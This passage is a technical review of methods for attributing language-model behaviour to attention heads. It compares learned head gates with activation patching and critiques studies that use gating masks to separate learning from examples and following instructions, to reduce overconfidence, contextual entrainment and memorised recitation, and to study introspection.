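Nam and colleagues next checked whether heads that activation patching had identified were also facilitating under CHG. They repeated two earlier patching studies on the instruction-tuned 3B model and fitted gates for the same tasks.

The first was by Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. It looked for heads that carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. Nam and colleagues used six of its tasks:

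- giving a word's opposite
- capitalising a word
- naming a country's capital
- translating from English to French
- putting a verb in the past tense
- making a noun plural

Each prompt has ten worked examples and a final query. The experimenter shuffles the example answers to hide the task, then inserts a head's average output from intact prompts and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. Todd and colleagues also showed that the heads with the largest effects carry information the model can use. They added the average outputs of ten such heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and inserted the sum into prompts with no examples. Average accuracy on the six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%.

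The second study was *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Yukang Yang and Jonathan Cohen worked on both this study and CHG. In the task, the model is given sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow either the pattern ABA or ABB, and has to complete a new one. Yang and colleagues originally identified three kinds of head in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Some represent a token by its role in the pattern, some predict the next role, and others retrieve the token that fills it.

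Yang and colleagues separated roles from tokens by pairing prompts such as "x y x" and "y x x". Both end in "x", but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. If copying a head's output between the two makes the model follow the other pattern, the head carries information about the role. To identify the heads that retrieve tokens, they used another pair in which both prompts follow the same pattern and only the tokens change places.

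Nam and colleagues selected heads with patching effects more than three standard deviations above the mean in the function-vector tasks, and heads with statistically significant effects in the pattern tasks. In both cases, the selected heads had higher average facilitation scores than the rest, with t(23.05) = 8.52 for the function-vector tasks and t(53.77) = 11.18 for the pattern tasks. A t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and values this large are very unlikely to arise by chance.

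These scores were the highest each head reached across 10 fits per function-vector task or 20 fits per pattern task. Taking the maximum makes sense if each fit keeps only one of several interchangeable heads, but it makes high scores easy to reach. In the syntax task, about 70% of heads reached 0.5 in at least one of ten fits, and more fits can only raise a head's maximum. The selected heads and the rest had the same number of fits, so the maximum alone does not explain the difference between them. However, the result does not show how reliably a single fit would find the heads that patching identifies.

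The comparison shows that heads with strong patching effects tend to score highly under CHG, but it does not measure how many high-scoring heads have a patching effect. Nam and colleagues expect many to have no such effect, because they consider patching more precise than CHG but more likely to miss heads. Their test cannot show how many of CHG's facilitating labels are mistaken.

A head can be correctly labelled facilitating and still show no patching effect, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. In the function-vector tasks, the shuffled prompt still contains the query and the question-and-answer format, so patching can miss a head that helps the model read that format, even if the head is essential.

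CHG also shares zero ablation's weakness on components whose output is nearly constant. In a separate experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero in a model choosing between two possible capital cities, which cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions.

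The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Patching requires running the model once for each head, although Li and Subramani use faster approximations based on gradients. Nam and colleagues report that CHG takes minutes even on models with billions of parameters, but a user has to repeat the fit to see how much the labels vary.

| | Single-head ablation | Activation patching | CHG |
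|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Prompts with a measurable result | Pairs of prompts that differ in a chosen feature | Prompts with correct answers of any length |
| Cost | One forward pass per head for each batch of prompts | One forward pass per head for each batch of pairs, plus the runs that supply the saved outputs | Minutes of gradient descent per fit, multiplied by the number of seeds |
| Two heads, either of which is enough | Misses both | Finds both when restoring a broken run; misses both when breaking a good one | Usually keeps one per fit, and the choice can vary with the seed |
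| Two heads, both of which are needed | Finds both | Misses both when restoring one at a time; finds both when breaking a good run | Keeps both if the first fit leaves both open |
| Meaning of a high score | The rest of the model cannot fully replace the head | The head carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer | For facilitation: the task needs the head once the fit has closed those it can spare |

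## Using learned gates to switch behaviours off

### Keeping one version of a task while breaking another

A facilitating label does not show which part of a task a head helps with. To give a word's opposite after ten examples, a model must first work out from the examples that the task is opposites, and then find the right word. CHG labels the heads for both steps facilitating because the task needs them all. Nam and colleagues try to separate the steps with contrastive CHG, which fits one set of gates to keep one version of a task working while breaking another. Both versions require the opposite, but one prompt has ten worked examples and the other replaces them with an instruction such as "Given an input word, generate the word with opposite meaning".

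The loss is the ordinary CHG loss on the version to keep, minus the same loss on the version to forget. Both use the same gates and the same λ, so the regularization terms cancel:

(NLL_keep − λ · Σ clip(z)) − (NLL_forget − λ · Σ clip(z)) = NLL_keep − NLL_forget

Nam and colleagues specify a negative λ, which would normally push gates towards 0, but λ has no effect in the printed formula. Either their fits used a different formula or nothing pushed the gates of unneeded heads in either direction. In the second case, the fits found a combination of gates that works, not the smallest set of heads for the retained version.

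The formula also favours thorough forgetting over careful retention, because NLL_keep cannot fall below 0 while NLL_forget can rise without limit. Lowering the probability of a forgotten answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by 4.6, enough to offset a fall in the probability of a retained answer from 90% to 0.9%.

Nam and colleagues used the six word tasks from their patching comparison and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, so the gates could not succeed merely by blocking particular answers. They did this in both directions, with each task held out in turn. Accuracy on the forgotten version of the held-out task fell to about zero, while accuracy on the retained version varied. The results for making nouns plural show how uneven retention can be:

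| Gates | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Keep examples, forget instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Keep instructions, forget examples | 0% | 21% |

The result held for four of the six tasks when the gates preserved the ability to learn from examples, and for three when they preserved the ability to follow instructions. It held in both cases only for English-to-French translation and the past tense, and in neither for finding opposites, the task Nam and colleagues use to explain the method. They conclude that the two abilities may rely on separable heads, but that this depends on the task, perhaps because some heads both identify a task and carry it out.

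The "instruction" prompts also contained one worked example, so the experiment compares ten examples against an instruction plus one example. Heads used to learn from examples could help with both kinds of prompt. Switching them off might partly explain why accuracy on plurals fell to 21% with the instruction prompts.

Finding gates that separate two prompt formats is also weaker evidence than it may seem. This model has 672 heads and probably many interchangeable circuits, so gradient descent can search many combinations of heads for one that separates the formats. A useful control would be to fit contrastive gates to two formats that differ only trivially, such as "Q:" and "A:" against "Input:" and "Output:". If the gates could separate those just as cleanly, then separating the original formats would be little evidence of how the model infers a task.

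### Do instructions and examples use different heads?

A patching study by Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, provides a cleaner comparison because its instruction prompts contain no examples. They extended Todd and colleagues' method from examples to instructions. They replaced each instruction with an uninformative text of similar length and probability, which was either a sequence sampled from the model, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. They then patched and scored each head as Todd and colleagues had.

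Davidson and colleagues took the 20 heads with the largest effects for instructions and the 20 with the largest effects for examples, across about 50 simple tasks. The two sets shared 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the top heads therefore differ, but the overlap is at least ten times what chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 would share only about 0.6 and 0.4 heads on average. The real overlap may be larger, because individual heads had smaller effects for instructions than for examples. This suggests that more heads are involved in following instructions, so a list of 20 misses more of them.

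They also built function vectors, which are sums of the top heads' average outputs, and added them to the residual stream. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction from below 20% to above 50%. Adding an instruction vector and an example vector together usually worked better than adding either alone. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so the benefit of combining them may come partly from the larger total addition rather than from different information.

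Evidence from training suggests that instructions and examples work through distinct mechanisms. In the OLMo 2 family, which has a released version from each stage of training, example vectors already worked in the base model, but instruction vectors became more effective after training on example responses and again after training on human preferences. In the Llama models, further training did not change how many top heads the two kinds of prompt shared. Davidson and colleagues suggest that further training adds a second way to infer a task instead of adapting the first.

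One of their results is hard to reconcile with the contrastive CHG results. They built mixed vectors by taking the top heads for one kind of prompt and using those heads' outputs on the other kind. The instruction heads mostly did better with outputs from example prompts than the example heads did with outputs from instruction prompts. This suggests that instruction heads play a minor part in learning from examples, and that example heads play a smaller part in following instructions. Breaking the use of examples should then do relatively little harm to instruction following. Yet for plurals in Nam and colleagues' experiment, it lowered performance on instruction prompts by 77 percentage points, while breaking instruction following lowered performance on example prompts by only 6. The worked example in their instruction prompts could explain the conflict, as could the difference between restoring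 a head's output and removing it. The results of both studies fit two partly overlapping sets of heads better than two separate ones.

### Masking heads behind overconfident answers

Ren and colleagues apply ordinary CHG to a behaviour that no prompt format isolates, which is giving wrong answers with high confidence. Their method, CoCHI, works on multiple-choice questions with four options:

1. Sort questions into four groups by whether the model is right and whether its confidence, the probability of its chosen answer, is at least 0.5.
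2. Take up to 10 questions from each group and fit CHG gates for each group separately. The target is the model's own answer, even when it is wrong.
3. Collect the heads that facilitate confident wrong answers and the heads that do not facilitate confident correct ones.
4. Rank the collected heads by the higher of their two gates, and set the top k to zero for every future question.

Ren and colleagues tried every number of heads from 1 to 20 and chose the one with the lowest calibration error among those that lowered accuracy by at most 1%. They recommend 6 to 8 heads in the main text, but their appendix lists 10 for Llama 3.1 8B, about 1% of its heads, and 8 for the other two models.

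Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, computed over groups of answers with similar confidence. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, masking gave Llama 3.1 8B an error of 0.0490. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the logits by one fitted number, gave 0.0569. The difference is slightly smaller than the spread between masking runs (0.0089). But masking also gave this model a lower error than temperature scaling on the other four question sets, so the improvement is probably real, though small.

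Masking averaged 61.2% accuracy, against 60.1% for temperature scaling, but its results varied much more between runs, with a spread of 6.3 percentage points against 0.6. Temperature scaling cannot change which answer ranks first, so 60.1% is also the unmodified model's accuracy. Some masked runs probably scored several points below that.

It is also unclear whether sorting answers by confidence helps much. Ren and colleagues tested other confidence thresholds, including 0.2. If the probabilities of the four options sum to 1, as their definition implies, the chosen answer always has a probability of at least 0.25, so a threshold of 0.2 counts every answer as high-confidence. Yet this threshold gave a calibration error of 0.0555, lower than thresholds of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 did.

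A comparison of masks on MMLU, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25, raises further doubts:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| CoCHI's top-ranked heads | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| "Interfering" with confident correct answers | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Not facilitating confident correct answers | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Facilitating confident wrong answers | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Both groups from step 3, without ranking | 0.22 | 0.39 |
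| Random | 0.21 | 0.43 |

Removing every head that facilitates confident wrong answers ruins the model. This is probably because most of these heads help with steps that correct answers also require, such as reading the question and producing a letter.

The "interfering" result is more surprising. Ren and colleagues' labelling rule gives this label to heads that Nam and colleagues would call irrelevant, so removing them should have done little harm. One possible reason for the drop to 0.43 is that each fit adjusted 1,024 gates on at most ten questions, and heads not needed for those questions may be essential for others.

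CoCHI will also rarely remove the heads that CHG identifies as harmful, which Nam and colleagues call interfering. These heads have low values for both gates, so they come near the bottom of CoCHI's ranking, which uses the higher of the two values.

Ren and colleagues describe the random mask as "size-matched" but do not state which mask it matches. It is unlikely to be the ten-head mask. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) removed random sets of 2% to 4% of the heads from six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy fell by only 4.1 points on average. A random mask that pushes accuracy below chance probably removes far more heads than that. If so, the control shows that large random masks reduce accuracy, but not that CoCHI's ten heads are a better choice than ten others. A fairer test would run the same search over k on random rankings.

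### On/off masks for other behaviours

Several 2026 studies, including Liu and Chu's main experiment, learn masks with gates of exactly 0 or 1. They fit these gates by gradient descent using a straight-through estimator, which runs the model with the hard gates but treats each gate as a smooth sigmoid when updating it. The researchers therefore optimise the same kind of intervention they later test. CHG's soft gates can settle at a value such as 0.4, and rounding them to 0 or 1 may change the model's behaviour. However, learning a single hard mask omits the second fit that CHG uses to tell irrelevant heads from the rest.

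Liu and Chu studied models' tendency to repeat sentences from the prompt. After "Paris is part of France", for example, a model asked which country Tokyo is in becomes more likely to answer with the sentence about Paris. Their loss has three parts:

- a penalty when the model prefers the sentence from the prompt to the answer it would give without that sentence
- a penalty for changing the model's next-token predictions when the prompt contains only the question
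- a penalty on the share of heads switched off

The first penalty fades once the model prefers its own answer. This avoids the problem with contrastive CHG's loss, which keeps rewarding forgetting after the behaviour is gone.

Liu and Chu fitted a separate mask for each of 16 kinds of fact, such as which country a city is in. Without a mask, a sentence's presence in the prompt raised its average log-probability per token by 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. The separate masks cut this increase to 0.05. They then took the heads that at least 8 of the 16 masks had switched off, 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Removing these shared heads cut the increase to 1.11, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

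The remaining 1.11 could come from heads that the model uses for only some kinds of fact, or from interchangeable heads, if different fits switched off different ones. Repeating the fit for one kind of fact from several seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

Removing the shared heads raised average accuracy from 60.7% to 64.5% when the prompt contained a distracting sentence. On prompts without one, accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average, but by 8.7 points for the base version of Gemma 2 9B.

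The behaviour in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a model's ability to report a change to its own activations. The researchers give the model ten labelled words. In some runs, they add a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of the words, without changing the text. The model has to name the altered position or answer "none".

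Zou and colleagues' masks each select exactly 32 heads from the middle layers. A mask replaces these heads' outputs at the last token of the prompt with outputs from another run on the same text, rather than zeroing them. They optimised one mask to produce "none" in altered runs by inserting outputs from unaltered runs, and another to produce position reports in unaltered runs by inserting outputs from altered runs.

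| Model | "None" in altered runs, before and after | Position reports in unaltered runs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7% → 81.5% | 10.6% → 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% → 60.7% | 37.2% → 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% → 80.7% | 12.2% → 62.6% |

Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects in validation tests. The two masks shared 16 to 18 heads in each model, compared with about 5 to 8 expected by chance. Zou and colleagues call the selected heads "gate heads", but they are ordinary attention heads, not gates in CHG's sense.

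Swapping outputs in this way is closer to activation patching with a learned choice of heads than to CHG. Zou and colleagues fixed the number of heads at 32 before the final tests, choosing the smallest size they tried that clearly beat random selection in all three models, so it does not measure how many heads the behaviour uses. They also kept only the 300 concepts whose positions each model identified best, so the rates are not typical of all concepts.

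The other two studies optimise their masks for or against a behaviour. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, optimised theirs only for general language modelling, then checked whether the model still recited its training data. Their loss penalises open gates and any rise in NLL above the full model's. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the mask removed 729 of 1,200 heads. Perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token, improved from 10.08 to 9.16 on Wikipedia text.

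The recitation test prompted the model with 32 tokens from a training document and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The learned mask cut the number of sequences that passed from 5,540 to 473, a 91.5% drop. Removing 729 random heads cut the number further, to 330, but raised perplexity to 146.82. A model that can barely predict text will also fail to recite it, so the learned mask's advantage is that it preserves general performance.

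The 91.5% figure probably overstates how much the model has forgotten. The full model recites every test sequence, so the number recited could only fall, and one different token is enough to fail the test. If the pruned model had a 7% chance of getting each token wrong, independently of the others, it would recite only about 10% of the sequences. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro caution that the weights are unchanged and that longer prompts or other ways of sampling text might still recover the training data.

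Their mask resembles CHG's removal gates without the retention gates, so it does not separate irrelevant heads from harmful ones. The improvement in perplexity suggests that at least some of the 729 heads were harmful on this text. A second fit that pushes the mask values towards 1 could help identify them.
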